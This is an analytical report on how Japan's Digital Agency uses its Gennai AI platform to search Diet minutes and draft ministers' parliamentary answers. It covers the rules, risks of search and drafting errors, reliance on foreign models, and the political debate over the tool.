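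Staff may not use AI to infer beliefs a person has not expressed or to predict what that person will do, and may not build profiles of individuals from several sources. This rule could matter particularly for Diet work, because officials preparing for a sitting want to know what the lawmaker will ask next. Using AI to work out likely follow-up questions from the subject seems unobjectionable, but feeding in a lawmaker's speeches, social media posts and press interviews to forecast that person's line of questioning looks much closer to what the rule forbids.

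The Standards came out alongside Agent Chat, a Gennai tool that carries out several steps in a row from one instruction. An early mistake can spread through all the later steps, so users must accept a list of warnings before they start. 春夏冬 reported that the agency plans stricter entry conditions, including a check of the user's knowledge, for a more powerful tool due around December.

### Dependence on foreign models

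Diet answers state the Japanese government's position, but in August every model in Gennai's chat menu was American. The digital policy plan that the Cabinet adopted in July 2026 warns that reliance on particular countries or companies could leave Japan in a subordinate position. The guideline adds that relying on a single family of models could entrench its biases in the text, and that a model with a poor grasp of Japan's language, culture and history could lead officials to publish statements against the national interest. For instance, a model asked about a territorial dispute might describe the competing claims neutrally when the minister's answer has to assert Japan's.

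Under a policy the government calls "AI sovereignty", Japan should be able to run its AI systems on its own terms, replace any part of them and withstand a cut-off. This applies to data, computing power, models and day-to-day operation. Processing in Japan, the ban on training and a design with replaceable components all serve this aim. During fiscal 2026 the agency is to compare Japanese and foreign models, including whether they lean towards particular values. The policy allows foreign models, and the agency says its principle is to choose on performance, regardless of origin, while also promoting Japanese models.

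The reply is strongest on confidentiality, but it doesn't fully address foreign access to data. Keeping data in Japan prevents a foreign government from getting it by seizing servers on its own soil. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad. Encryption can protect stored files if only the Japanese government holds the keys, but a model generally has to process readable text.

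The government's response to the risk of relying on so few suppliers is still mostly at the planning stage. The Cabinet's AI plan of July 2026 presents Gennai as a platform that does not depend too heavily on any one company or model, which was a generous description of a platform with two suppliers from one country. The government intends to develop a system that can switch to a substitute model if a supplier fails or withdraws, but not until fiscal 2027, which starts about three months after the drafting app is due in full service. If the app's model became unavailable during the budget debates, officials could go back to writing answers without AI, as they did until this year. The Diet would still get its answers, but later at night.

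Slanted wording is the hardest worry to settle by choosing a Japanese model. A domestic model may handle polite official Japanese and the country's history better, but it can also invent a precedent or soften a commitment. If it is weaker overall, officials could have more mistakes to find. For an established policy, the wording of past answers should matter more than the model's origin, because officials can give the model that wording and compare the draft with it. A new subject has no past answers to compare with, so the model's usual phrasing could shape the first draft that everyone else edits.

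## Searching past answers and source documents

Once a division receives a question, the official in charge normally looks up what the government has already told the Diet on the subject. This comes before drafting because an existing position largely determines what the new answer can say. An official who finds the earlier answer after drafting might have to start again.

Two documents from spring 2025 show how closely answers can depend on each other. The Diet was debating a bill to have a private body build a database of civil court judgments under the justice minister's supervision. The Justice Ministry (法務省) prepared a reply for a House of Representatives committee on 25 April, where Rina Yoshikawa of Sanseito was asking why the state would not run the database itself. The ministry argued that private companies already had the expertise, which the state would have to spend heavily to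 acquire, and that people might doubt the fairness of the state editing judgments in cases to which it was a party. On 22 May, Yukiko Kada of the Japan Innovation Party was to ask about the bill's background and purpose in the House of Councillors. The ministry's draft for that sitting again centred the scheme on a supervised private body. If the ministry had suggested there that the state might take over later, Kada could have asked why it was no longer worried about fairness.

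The ministry also attached resolutions from 2022 to the May draft as source documents. In them, committees of both chambers had asked for court judgments to be easy for the public to research and analyse.

### The minutes database

The main public source is a database of Diet minutes that the two chambers run jointly with the National Diet Library. It holds the minutes of all plenary and committee sittings since the first Diet session opened in May 1947. Users can search by keyword and narrow the results by chamber, session, meeting, date or speaker, as the National Diet Library (2025) explains in its training slides *インターネットで使える国立国会図書館の立法情報*. Each result shows the keyword in context, with the speaker's name and a link to the printed page.

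The library also runs an index of laws, which links each bill to the minutes of its debates and lists later amendments. For a question about a particular statute, the index is often the safer place to start, because the official doesn't have to guess which words a minister used.

In the Digital Agency's staff survey of summer 2025, one user complained that some committee minutes went online more than a month after the meeting, so the search app could not find the latest answers. Such a delay would matter most when the Diet is busiest. The two Justice Ministry drafts were only 27 days apart, so if the April minutes were that late, the official writing the May draft would have had to rely on the ministry's own files.

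Editing presumably accounts for part of the wait. Yumiko Kinjo (2017) of the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics described the process in *言語資料としての国会会議録*. Stenographers worked in pairs for five to ten minutes at a time and wrote out their notes, and reviewers then checked and corrected the text. They removed fillers, tidied word order and supplied missing particles. A 2012 study that Kinjo cited found that the minutes differed from a strict transcript in 13% of words on average.

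The user who complained about the delay suggested transcribing the video of the sittings, which appears sooner. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that Gennai now has an app that searches transcripts of Diet broadcasts. These transcripts may differ from the edited minutes, so anyone who quotes them should check them against the minutes once those are out. Mikitaka Masuyama (2017) presented a system in *国会審議映像検索システムとその SNS 的活用の可能性* that uses speech recognition to match the minutes to the recording and plays the passage where a given statement occurs. An official can use such a system to confirm who spoke and in what tone, but only after the minutes exist.

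### From a plain question to a list of answers

According to a Digital Agency guide, the official types a question into the search app in ordinary Japanese. A language model turns this into several search terms, including synonyms, and the app searches the minutes with different combinations of them. It then lists question-and-answer pairs by relevance, each with a score such as 90%, and summarises the main points. The list gives the date of each debate and a web link, which one respondent in the 2025 survey called very useful.

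Ken Yasuda, one of the agency's legal staff, demonstrates this in the guide by asking whether a baby's My Number Card, the national identity card, needs a photograph. The model adds other terms for a baby, such as "under one year old", and the app gives the answer, based on the minutes, that only infants under one can have a card without a photo.

As the agency describes it, the app searches for words, and the model mainly supplies search terms. Some other search systems convert each passage into numbers that represent its meaning and compare those instead. With a word search, officials can read the list of terms and notice if an obvious one is missing. The relevance score is harder to interpret because the agency does not explain how the system calculates it. It is best read as a ranking, since an answer could score 90% even if the government reversed that position last month.

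Suppose a minister once said that it was up to each municipality whether to waive lunch fees (給食費の無償化). An official who runs an ordinary keyword search of the minutes for 学校給食 (school lunch) and 無料 (free) would miss this answer, because it contains neither word. Searching for 給食 (lunch) alone would find it, but also decades of debate about milk and food poisoning. In the search app, the official could type "Will the government make school lunches free?" The model would probably suggest 給食費 and 無償化 among its terms, and the search would find the answer.

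A specialist in the education ministry would have typed 無償化 anyway, so the app should help most with searches by newcomers and questions outside an official's own field. Keyword search is still better for finding every use of an exact phrase, for example to establish when a minister first promised to "eliminate" a waiting list. It gives the same result each time, whereas a model may generate different search terms on a second try.

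The agency also recommends using the app to plan policy. In its example, an official asks about the main recent issues in civil service reform, the model searches for terms such as pay and personnel evaluation, and the summary lists recruitment, pay and long working hours. The list is reasonable, but it is harder to check than the example of the baby's photo, because a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell whether an issue is missing.

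### The reference library

The drafting app has its own reference library, where staff register past answers, prepared questions and answers, and source documents. The AI searches and organises this material for the draft. Staff can add an answer from a morning sitting that afternoon, without waiting for the minutes.

It can also hold material that never appears in the minutes. The Justice Ministry, for example, added notes below its April 2025 reply to Yoshikawa on what database companies and a legal research foundation had told an expert panel about AI tools for removing names from judgments. The next drafter would want these notes even if the minister or official never mentioned them in the committee.

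The library covers only what staff have registered. If the finance ministry has answered a question about lunch subsidies, an education ministry library will not contain the answer until someone adds it. Searches can also miss key terms in old printouts because of character recognition errors. Officials will still need the wider sources, and the agency says they can keep using the search app, the broadcast transcripts and the chat app alongside the new one. Gennai's apps can also draw on the shared government collection, which the agency estimated in September at more than 18 million pages, with official gazettes going back to May 1947.

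Staff can put a finished draft back into the library as material for later answers, adding it to the "past answers and prepared questions and answers". That saves work, but the category mixes answers given in parliament with answers that were only prepared, and the two have different political weight. A minister may depart from the prepared text, and lawmakers never ask many of the questions officials prepare for. If the app later offered an unused reply as a precedent, the drafter might believe the government was committed to something it had never said in public. The reply might also reveal a concession the ministry was holding back. Staff could avoid both problems by marking each entry as delivered or not delivered, and by replacing the draft with the official wording once the minutes are published.

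### Answering from fetched documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds documents and a model writes from them. Apolitical reports that the drafting app and other Gennai apps for administrative work use this method. The Digital Agency's design principles are consistent with this, since they rule out relying only on a model's general knowledge.

A model's training data ends at some date, and the model may reproduce the gist of a minister's answer but not its wording. Supplying the relevant passage reduces the model's need to guess and lets the official compare the reply with the source. The model can still misread the passage, add to it or ignore it, so Apolitical overstates the benefit when it calls retrieval the feature that makes the output reliable enough to use. If the search finds the wrong passages, a model that follows them accurately will give a wrong answer that cites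 a genuine source.

*PeerQA* (2025) tested models on questions that peer reviewers had raised about scientific papers. When GPT-3.5 read a whole paper and named the evidence for its answers, it was far worse at locating that evidence than a dedicated search model. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how the models in Gennai would perform. The result is still a good reason to show officials the passages that the search fetched, instead of references that the model wrote itself.

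The other limit is that some questions have no answer in the documents. *JDocQA* (2024) presents a set of questions about Japanese public documents, including ministry files, and some of them cannot be answered from the documents. It says that training a model on these should help curb hallucination, but warns that the model might still hallucinate. A drafter needs to know when no minister has ever addressed a question, because the new answer will then set the government's position and need approval at a higher level. A system that always returns something makes this easy to miss.

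Some Gennai users reported similar problems in 2025. One respondent sometimes got wrong answers even after pointing the tool to a specific source, and another could not tell which parts of a document a summary was based on. These were individual comments among 110 responses, and they were about the platform in general. The chat models at the time were Nova Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often, but officials still need to recognise them.

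### How a search goes wrong

A missed answer is the hardest failure to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The signs are indirect, such as results that all come from one committee or stop several years ago, or derived terms that leave out the legal name of the scheme. An official who suspects a gap can search again with the name of the statute, or follow the law index to the debates on the bill. The drafting app later checks for contradictions, but it can hardly catch a conflict with an answer that the search missed.

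Checking dates helps officials spot superseded answers. Suppose the minister who left lunch fees to the municipalities had a successor who promised national funding. Both answers fit the question, and the older one may rank higher because its wording is closer. Similarly, if a minister had said before the exemption that every card needs a photo, that answer would closely match Yasuda's question about the baby's photo but would now be wrong. Officials can avoid most such errors by reading the newest results first and checking whether the law has changed since.

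Software is more likely than the minutes to introduce errors about who said what. Kinjo described how staff in the room recorded who was speaking, whether the chair had called on that person, and who interrupted. Errors can arise when software divides the text into passages and a model condenses them. If a lawmaker begins, "The government has promised free lunches", the summary might present this as the government's own statement. Officials should check the minutes when a summary names no speaker or sounds more like criticism than policy. They also need to know the speaker's office, because a Supreme Court official's remarks on hiring judges, for instance, do not commit the justice minister.

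Some sittings make it harder to match answers to questions. In the Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly, members put all their questions in one speech, and the governor and bureau chiefs then answer the ones in their fields. Ohsugi, Akiba and Masuyama note in *会議議事録を対象とした議論構造解析と議題生成による議会レポートの自動生成* that readers struggle to match replies to questions. The assembly has staff rearrange the record into single questions and answers for the public, a task the researchers set out to automate. Plenary sittings of the Diet follow a similar pattern, so a search app that pairs questions with answers should be more reliable on committee minutes, where the two usually alternate.

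The last failure is a summary that drops a qualification, turning "We will consider waiving lunch fees once we have secured stable funding" into "the government will waive lunch fees". The risk is greater in Japanese because the verb comes at the end of the sentence. If the software cuts a passage a few words short, it may keep the mention of waiving fees but lose "will consider". When a summary sounds firmer than ministers usually do, the official should read the whole answer, looking for phrases such as "at present" (現時点で) and "in principle" (原則として).

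### Tests on parliamentary records

Published research covers parts of this job better than the whole. Much of the Japanese work uses the minutes of local assemblies. *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2016 project to build a collection of minutes from all 47 prefectures, and QA Lab-PoliInfo-2, a shared research task from 2020. One entry in that task, *Summarizing Utterances from Japanese Assembly Minutes using Political Sentence-BERT-based Method* (2020), took a model that compares the meaning of sentences, adapted it to political language, and used it to summarise debates in the Tokyo assembly. The researchers stressed that who said what matters more in assembly minutes than in the minutes of ordinary meetings, because voters judge candidates on their consistency.

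In an earlier exercise, the system was given a summary and had to find the sentences in the minutes that it was based on, which is closer to what a careful official does. A tool that did this well could help catch qualifications that a summary had left out, but it would not show whether a search had found every relevant answer since 1947.

The nearest recent parallel to Gennai's search is ParliamentRAG, a retrieval system for Italian parliamentary proceedings presented in *Who Speaks Matters* (2026). It takes account of each speaker's authority, balances the parliamentary groups and gives quotations that users can trace. Its developers compared it with NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a user's own documents, running on Gemini 3.0. They measured balance and the faithfulness of quotations automatically, and had experts judge the quality of the replies. They chose a general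 product for comparison because they knew of no competing system with a peer-reviewed evaluation.

A Japanese official would want ParliamentRAG's traceable quotations and weighting by speaker, but not its balance, because the drafter needs the government's latest statement from the minister responsible. Opposition speeches on the same subject are background at best. ParliamentRAG's scores would therefore not show how well the search app works, even if the Diet's minutes resembled Italy's. The French government's work is less similar to the search app, since *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that summarises new legislative proposals for officials and does not search past statements.

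The Digital Agency claims that its search app lowers the risk of missing something, but its guide does not report how many relevant answers the app finds or misses. The agency could test the app with material the ministries already have. For example, it could enter the April 2026 question about assistant judges, limit the search to older minutes and check whether the app returns the March 2023 answer that the Justice Ministry attached. A few hundred such cases from different ministries would give a usable success rate. Because officials found the attached answers themselves, the test would show whether the app matches their searches, but not reveal precedents that both had missed.

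## Analysing the question and writing the draft

While the search app only finds earlier answers, the drafting app also analyses the new question and drafts an answer for the speaker. In its August slides, the Digital Agency argued that the rush before a sitting leaves officials little time to think about the substance. The agency wants the app to reduce the time officials spend collecting material and typing, so that they can consider the purpose of the question and the background to the policy.

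The agency published an outline of the prototype on 30 October, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun described its functions in order. An older question illustrates what each function would have to handle. On 22 May 2025 Katsuo Yakura of Komeito was due to ask the justice minister about the bill for a database of civil court judgments. According to the Justice Ministry's draft answer, Yakura feared that AI trained on the judgments might give biased or mistaken results, that false information based on them might spread on social media, and that nobody could respond quickly if it did. He wanted to know whether the minister was considering countermeasures. The ministry wrote its reply before it had access to Gennai.

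### Sorting out the question

When a question notice arrives, the official enters it in the app, and the question analysis function sets out the main points and what the lawmaker wants to know. In one long sentence, Yakura raises two risks (AI errors and their spread online), claims that no quick response currently exists, and asks whether the minister is considering countermeasures. Listing these parts makes a tired drafter less likely to write at length about the risks and overlook the request.

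The function works only from the notice. If a lawmaker's office sends a single line such as "on AI and court data", the model can produce a guess at the lawmaker's intention that may look as orderly as a real analysis. A division could then spend an hour working on a question the lawmaker will not ask.

The app lists points about the question's purpose and background for the official to confirm at the question meeting. In Yakura's case, the official might have asked whether a quick response meant removing posts, penalising users or cutting off their access to the database. The official might also have asked whether he wanted the justice minister to speak about social media in general, which is largely the responsibility of other ministries. The list should be most useful to junior staff and to anyone sent to a meeting on a subject outside their work, since an experienced official would raise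 these points without it. It doesn't help when the lawmaker's office has marked the notice "no enquiries".

Analysing the question may matter more than drafting the answer. If officials misread the question, even a well-researched, well-written draft will answer the wrong one, and they may not find out until the minister delivers it in committee.

### The answer policy and the drafts

Staff can register an "answer policy" (答弁方針) in the app that sets out the speaker's post and organisation, the committee and the level of detail. The app adjusts the writing to match.

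The speaker's post matters because a minister usually states the government's position, while a senior official supplies figures and explains procedures. The Justice Ministry wrote its reply to Yakura for the minister and kept it general. In a note below the spoken text, the ministry added that the body running the database could end a user's contract for reasons set out in a ministerial ordinance, but conceded that this was hard to call a quick response. A bureau chief answering the same question might have opened with the contract rule. An official using the app would have to choose the right post and level of detail to get either version.

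Registering a policy once saves staff from retyping the same instructions every evening, and it should give answers from different divisions a similar style. But staff have to keep the policy up to date, because the app will keep following it even if a new minister prefers short answers or wants to concede a point that the previous minister did not.

The AI then writes the draft, which staff revise on the screen. Jiji Press reported in *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* that it can use past answers and Diet minutes to produce several versions within minutes. If only the phrasing varies, the extra versions just give the official more to read. If the ministry would "consider" a way to remove false information in one draft but "watch developments" in another, choosing between them is a policy decision. The drafter may make that choice alone late in the evening, and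 superiors who receive only one draft won't know there was an alternative. A division can avoid this by agreeing on the main line of the answer before anyone generates a draft.

### Follow-up questions and the Word file

The app also suggests follow-up questions. The obvious one for Yakura would have been "So is there a quick remedy or not?", and the ministry's note on ending contracts gave the minister something to say in reply. A model should be able to predict a question like this, because the lawmaker asked about a quick response and the draft doesn't offer one. It is much less likely to predict that a lawmaker will bring up a story from that morning's newspaper.

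This function could create work. If the app adds ten questions to those officials already expect, a cautious superior may ask for replies to all ten, and someone has to check and approve each reply. The time saved on the main answer would then be spent on answers that no minister delivers. Ministries could prevent this by limiting how many suggested questions a drafter has to cover.

After a check for contradictions, staff can export the draft as a Word file. They still have to agree the text with other ministries and get it approved in their own, which the agency's outline explicitly leaves to them, so much of the rewriting will probably happen after the export.

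### "Political judgment" as a writing style

According to Jiji Press, the app can adjust an answer's style to its purpose. A "policy explanation" mode makes the direction of policy clear, and a "political judgment" mode reflects political considerations. Jiji Press gave no sample answer from either mode. The modes may be ready-made answer policies, although Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the outline mentions only policies that staff register themselves.

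Yakura's question shows how much a draft that explains policy could differ from one that takes account of politics. To explain the policy, drafters would describe what the bill provides, how the private body would keep the data accurate and what its contracts with users allow. To take account of the politics, they have to decide whether the minister admits that no quick remedy exists, promises to look for one, or refers to a wider government policy. The ministry chose to refer to the wider policy. It wrote that the government would deal with the risks under its overall policy on AI, and that the ministry would watch how people used the data and take necessary steps, including informing users. Promising only this was a political choice, even though the text reads like an explanation.

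The mode's name fits badly with the agency's principle that staff are responsible for judging policy, working out the government's view and settling the content of the answer, and must not leave their judgment to AI. The principle is only a general answer to the objection. Neither Jiji Press nor Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported an explanation of how this mode fits it.

The best defence of the mode is that it affects only the wording. An official might instruct the app to acknowledge the lawmaker's concern, promise no new law and mention the government-wide policy, and the mode would phrase this tactfully. Human speechwriters do the same for a minister who has already decided what to say. If that is all the mode does, it is fairly harmless, though its name is misleading.

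The defence fails if the official gives no such instruction. Yakura asked whether the minister was considering countermeasures, and nobody can write a reply to that without taking a position or deliberately avoiding one. The model's draft would do one or the other based on past answers and patterns in its training data. The model would have no information about what the ruling parties had agreed that morning or what the minister had told Yakura in private. Officials could still overrule the draft, but late at night, approving a fluent draft is easier than starting again from a different position. Blocking the app from producing a draft until an official has entered the main line of the answer would reduce this risk more than renaming the mode would.

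### How the agency built the app

The Digital Agency has scheduled its project for the app from April 2026 to March 2027. It is one of two projects to develop and test advanced AI applications, and the other involves the health ministry's bureau for the employment environment and equal employment. The drafting project will still be running during the first three months of full service, when the Budget Committees normally do much of their work, so the agency should have a developer under contract to repair the app if it fails under a heavy load of questions.

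The August slides include the name of the contractor, NTT Docomo Business, but not the contract price. In January the Digital Agency told its AI advisory board about a Government AI programme in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. That programme may have paid for the app. Without the contract price, nobody outside the government can compare the cost with the hours saved.

Using a contractor is unusual for Gennai. Digital Agency staff write most of its apps themselves, and the agency explained in September that a government that knows its own work can respond faster to what users need. For the drafting app, the agency instead drew on users' knowledge by recruiting 102 officials from 16 ministries as evaluators through an open call. All had long experience of Diet work. They commented on the screen layout, the ease of use and the functions they needed, and the agency says it has already acted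 on some of their suggestions. Younger officials gave their views at the July workshop.

Experienced evaluators are good at spotting a draft that would get a minister into trouble, but they are poor stand-ins for a second-year official who can't yet tell a sound draft from one that only seems sound, and who may rely on the app most. Volunteers who help develop an AI tool are also likely to be keener on it than their colleagues. The trial in the current session should reach a more typical group, provided that the agency also asks officials who tried the app once and gave up on it.

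Staff may soon have alternatives to the drafting app on Gennai itself. With the platform's newer agent tools, they can write "skills", which are work procedures that an AI agent carries out step by step, and the agency plans a marketplace for sharing them. The agency's August list of possible skills included drafting Diet answers, drafting replies to written questions and checking for consistency with past answers. A division could write its own drafting skill and share it with other ministries. That skill might suit the division's subject better than the general app does, but the 102 evaluators would not have reviewed it.

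### Earlier attempts and a similar tool in Tokyo

GovInsider's *Japan trials AI for parliament use*, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, described a government trial in which officials would feed five years of parliamentary records into an AI system that would then help them draft answers. If the trial went well, the government planned to extend AI to other parts of the administration. The trial dates from late 2016 and is generally associated with the economy ministry. Its results are unclear, but it evidently did not change how ministries work. Six years later, the personnel bureau's questionnaire showed that few workplaces used digital tools of any kind to prepare answers. Language models that could write several fluent paragraphs on request appeared only after the trial had begun.

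In March 2023 Kazuma Nakatani, an opposition lawmaker, asked Prime Minister Fumio Kishida questions that he had generated with ChatGPT. This was partly a demonstration, but it suggests a limit on how much work a drafting app can save. Lawmakers and their staff can use AI too, and a tool that produces twenty detailed questions in a minute could create more work for the ministries than the app saves.

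Local government is a closer comparison. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's welfare and public health bureaus asked for a tool that would show past answers and a draft as soon as staff entered a question. They kept past answers in several places and tracked the progress of new ones by hand on a whiteboard. Many people handled each draft, and its successive versions ended up in different folders.

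With the start-up Public Technologies, the bureaus built and tested a system that manages documents, searches past answers, helps draft new ones and tracks progress. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government reports that staff tried it in a mock exercise and answered an 11-item questionnaire, and that the developers made improvements in response. A mock exercise can show whether people find a tool convenient, but it is weaker evidence of how the tool performs when a real question arrives late and several superiors want changes.

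The interesting difference is progress tracking, which is not among the functions the Digital Agency has described for its own app. Those functions end with a Word file, the stage at which the Tokyo bureaus' trouble with versions began. A ministry that already circulates its drafts on a shared platform, as the Foreign Ministry does, may not need progress tracking. Others may get a first draft sooner but then lose the time saved working out which copy is the latest.

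### Formulaic language

The Tokyo bureaus hoped their system would make the quality of answers more consistent. In the Diet, more consistent answers can also all sound the same. Mizuho Umemura of Sanseito raised the concern about formulaic language in May 2026. Digital Today reported that she also asked Matsumoto that month how far generative AI was helping to streamline officials' work.

Officials were writing formulaic answers long before they had Gennai. In its reply to Yakura, the Justice Ministry agreed that the data could be used "as you point out", called an accurate and unbiased database essential, and said it would watch the situation and take necessary steps. Most of these phrases would work equally well in answers on unrelated subjects.

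A language model is likely to strengthen the habit of using stock phrases, because in a Diet answer they are usually the most likely next words. Giving the model past answers makes those phrases even more likely. If many ministries use one app, their answers may also become more alike. These are inferences from how the technology works and what the agency has said about the app. The government has not published a comparison of answers written with and without it.

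Some stock phrases are worth keeping, and an app that reworded "will consider" just to avoid repetition would do harm. When the Justice Ministry's April 2026 draft had the minister decline to comment on the hiring of assistant judges, the familiar wording reflected a limit on the minister's role. Repetition is a fault when it hides the lack of an answer, as when Yakura asked about countermeasures and the ministry promised "necessary" steps but named only one, informing users.

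AI could make it easier to produce answers with no concrete content without anyone noticing. An official who has to write the text unaided will eventually realise that there is nothing concrete to say, and may then ask a colleague or superior whether the ministry can offer something. If AI supplies a fluent draft, the official may never realise this.

The app could also help counter the habit. Its question analysis already lists what the lawmaker wants to know, so an official can go through the list and mark where the draft deals with each point. In Yakura's case, an official would have found that the reply covered the risks but dealt poorly with the request for countermeasures. This check takes a minute or two and needs no new software. Whether officials do it will depend on whether they use the time they save to think about the answer, as the agency intends, or to move on to the next question.

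Outsiders could measure part of the effect, because the Diet publishes its minutes. A researcher could count how often answers repeat long strings of words from earlier ones, and compare sessions before and after January 2027. The comparison would be much stronger if ministries recorded which answers they drafted with the app. Otherwise, a rise in repetition might just mean that lawmakers asked the same questions more often.

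### Finished answers as material for new ones

Staff can add finished drafts back to the reference library, so an answer written with AI can shape later ones. There is no published evidence yet of how strongly this affects the wording or accuracy of answers. The prototype is about five weeks old, so few drafts can have been reused this way.

The nearest research is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024), which reports what happened when models were trained on text written by earlier models. Over several generations, the models lost the rarer features of the original data and their output became worse. Gennai's suppliers are not allowed to train their models on officials' drafts, so a returned draft changes only what the model reads for the next answer. The study is therefore a reason to watch for a loss of variety, but it can't be used to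 predict how large the loss would be. Deleting a bad draft from the library also removes its influence on new drafts, whereas a trained model is much harder to repair.

This example of how a loop might develop is hypothetical. Suppose the app had drafted the reply to Yakura and staff had saved it. A year later, another lawmaker asks about AI and court judgments. The saved reply is likely to rank high in a search, since it was written for almost the same question and uses the same words. The bill, the expert panel's report and the committee resolutions may rank lower because they are longer and use other terms. The new draft would then repeat the promise to "watch how people use the data", and the drafter might never ask what the ministry had seen in the meantime. By the third round, the phrase would look like settled policy with several precedents.

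Errors could spread in the same way. If a saved answer gave the wrong number of database users, later drafts could repeat it, and each repetition would make the number look better supported. The contradiction check might reinforce the mistake because it compares new text with past answers.

Officials have always copied from old answers, and copying by hand also spreads mistakes. The app makes copying faster and blends several old texts into one new paragraph, so the drafter may not know where each sentence came from. Staff could limit the spread of mistakes by saving each answer with its supporting documents, noting whether AI wrote the first draft, and setting a date for its review. Drafters should check figures against the original source every time, even if several earlier answers agree.

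These habits depend on people who know the subject well enough to doubt a familiar sentence. The Digital Agency acknowledges in its August slides that relying too heavily on AI can weaken critical thinking and skills. It wants users to keep enough expertise to judge the output and do important work when AI is unavailable, and junior staff in particular to master the basics. In Diet work, the app does much of the searching and first drafting that used to teach them those basics. Divisions may need to have new officials write some answers without it, preferably on evenings when the notices come early.

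## Checking the draft and answering for it in parliament

Five checks should catch mistakes in the app's draft before a minister reads it out. The app first compares the draft with past answers and reference material. The Digital Agency reserves the other four checks for people: the official in charge compares the draft with the documents, other ministries agree to the text, superiors approve it, and the minister reviews it last.

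### The contradiction check and the checks by people

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the app's contradiction check looks for places where the draft disagrees with reference material or earlier answers. It tests consistency rather than truth, so it would probably flag a draft that corrected a figure ministers had long got wrong. It should also flag every deliberate change of policy. Those warnings are useful because someone will have to defend the change in committee, but officials who see many warnings about things they already know may start to ignore them. The agency has not published how often the check misses contradictions or raises false alarms.

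According to AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026), the agency considers checking the consistency of wording and content one of the routine tasks that leave officials too little time for substance. Yet it expects officials to check consistency themselves after the app has done so. The app saves them little time at this stage if they repeat the whole comparison, but skipping it would break the agency's rule. The app's warnings are probably most useful as a list of sentences to check first.

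The agency does not guarantee the accuracy of the app's output because of the risk of hallucination. It asks officials to check the facts against the source documents and to confirm that the text is consistent with past answers and government policy and is appropriately worded. The warning covers the information the app displays as well as the draft, so checking a sentence only against the app's summary of a source is not enough.

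Other ministries can catch mistakes in their own fields, and superiors can spot promises the ministry can't keep. But later reviewers tend to have less time and see less of the underlying material. A minister with thirty answers to read before breakfast can decide whether to endorse a position but doesn't have time to redo the research.

### A worked example

The draft below is a constructed example that gets real facts wrong. In November 2026 an opposition lawmaker asks the minister in charge of the civil service what the government is doing about officials' overtime. The app drafts a three-sentence answer and attaches a source to each sentence.

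| Sentence in the draft | Attached source | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "In the latest survey, ministries finished their answers at 1:48 a.m. on average." | The personnel bureau's 2025 survey | The bureau published a newer survey on 14 September 2026, with an average of 1:27 a.m. |
| "Under the parties' agreement, lawmakers give notice by noon two days before a sitting." | The agreement of 1999 | The parties replaced the deadline in 2014 with a promise to try to give notice promptly. |
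| "In fiscal 2024, Diet answers caused 5,121 officials to work over 100 hours of overtime in a month." | National Personnel Authority figures | The figure covers overtime for every reason, not just Diet work. |

The outdated time could easily get past the official. Anyone who opens the attached survey will find 1:48 there and mark the sentence as correct. The contradiction check will pass it too if the reference library holds the 2025 survey and nobody has added the new one. The official can catch the mistake by looking for a newer edition before comparing the numbers. Otherwise, the best chance of catching it is when other parts of the government are asked to agree to the draft. The personnel bureau runs the survey and would recognise last year's result, but only if the ministry sends it the draft.

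The contradiction check has a fair chance of catching the old notice deadline if the library includes one of the later agreements. If the library has only older answers, they would seem to confirm the sentence. Superiors should also notice the error, because they have spent years waiting for notices that came much later than noon. But in 2025 the belief that the deadline still applied was common enough that the Constitutional Democratic Party wrote its memo to rebut it, so an experienced superior could share the mistake. If it reached the chamber, this would be the most damaging of the three errors, because the minister would be accusing lawmakers of breaking a rule that their own parties had replaced.

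The overtime sentence has the right number and a real source, so a check that compares figures will find a match, and superiors may approve the sentence because they remember the number. The official's comparison with the source should catch the error, but only if the official checks whether the source supports "caused" as well as "5,121". The minister might also catch it by asking whether Diet work really accounted for all 5,121.

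A corrected answer would give the average as 1:27, say that the parties have agreed to try to give notice promptly, and describe the 5,121 as officials who worked heavy overtime of any kind. These corrections take a few minutes once someone has noticed the errors. A survey invented by the model would be easier to catch than any of these errors, because the official would look for it and find nothing.

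### The exchange of 27 May

On 27 May 2026, in a plenary sitting of the House of Councillors, Matsumoto told Mizuho Umemura of Sanseito that Gennai had drafted his answer. People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, gives that date for the sitting, and ITmedia reported the exchange the same day. Matsumoto said that staff draft and check the text and the minister approves it, but he did not mention the layers of approval in between or any agreement with other ministries. He may have simplified the process, or an answer about his own agency's system may have needed fewer signatures.

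According to Digital Today, his reason for not giving AI's share as a number was that the whole process is hard to quantify. That is a reasonable objection to a single percentage, because staff might keep nine tenths of the model's words and still decide the one sentence that matters, or rewrite everything around a position the model suggested. But if staff save the first AI draft, they can calculate a narrower number, the share of that draft that remains in the text the minister delivers. A share near 100% across many answers would be a reason to ask how carefully anyone was reading them.

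Umemura worried that AI would make answers formulaic. Matsumoto replied that it would have the opposite effect, because staff who finished a draft sooner could spend longer on its content and on detailed checks. He expected the answers to become "more courteous and constructive".

### The criticism and Matsumoto's defence

A newspaper editorial on 31 May criticised the use of AI for Diet answers, and Matsumoto responded at a press conference on 2 June. SendTech Times' *Japan's Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers*, which draws on a report by CNET Japan, reports that he accepted two of the editorial's points. He agreed that lawmakers should send their questions earlier to spare officials, since some arrive between six and seven in the evening and the work can then run late into the night even with Gennai. He also agreed that debate would lose its meaning if the questioner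 and the government both relied on AI.

He rejected the idea that Gennai assembles its answers only from the internet. He said the system finds schemes and past answers relevant to a question and sometimes outlines a draft, and that the government planned to add more official data to it. This addresses a complaint about where the material comes from but not one about who does the thinking, because a model's output can determine the main line of the reply even when its sources are reliable.

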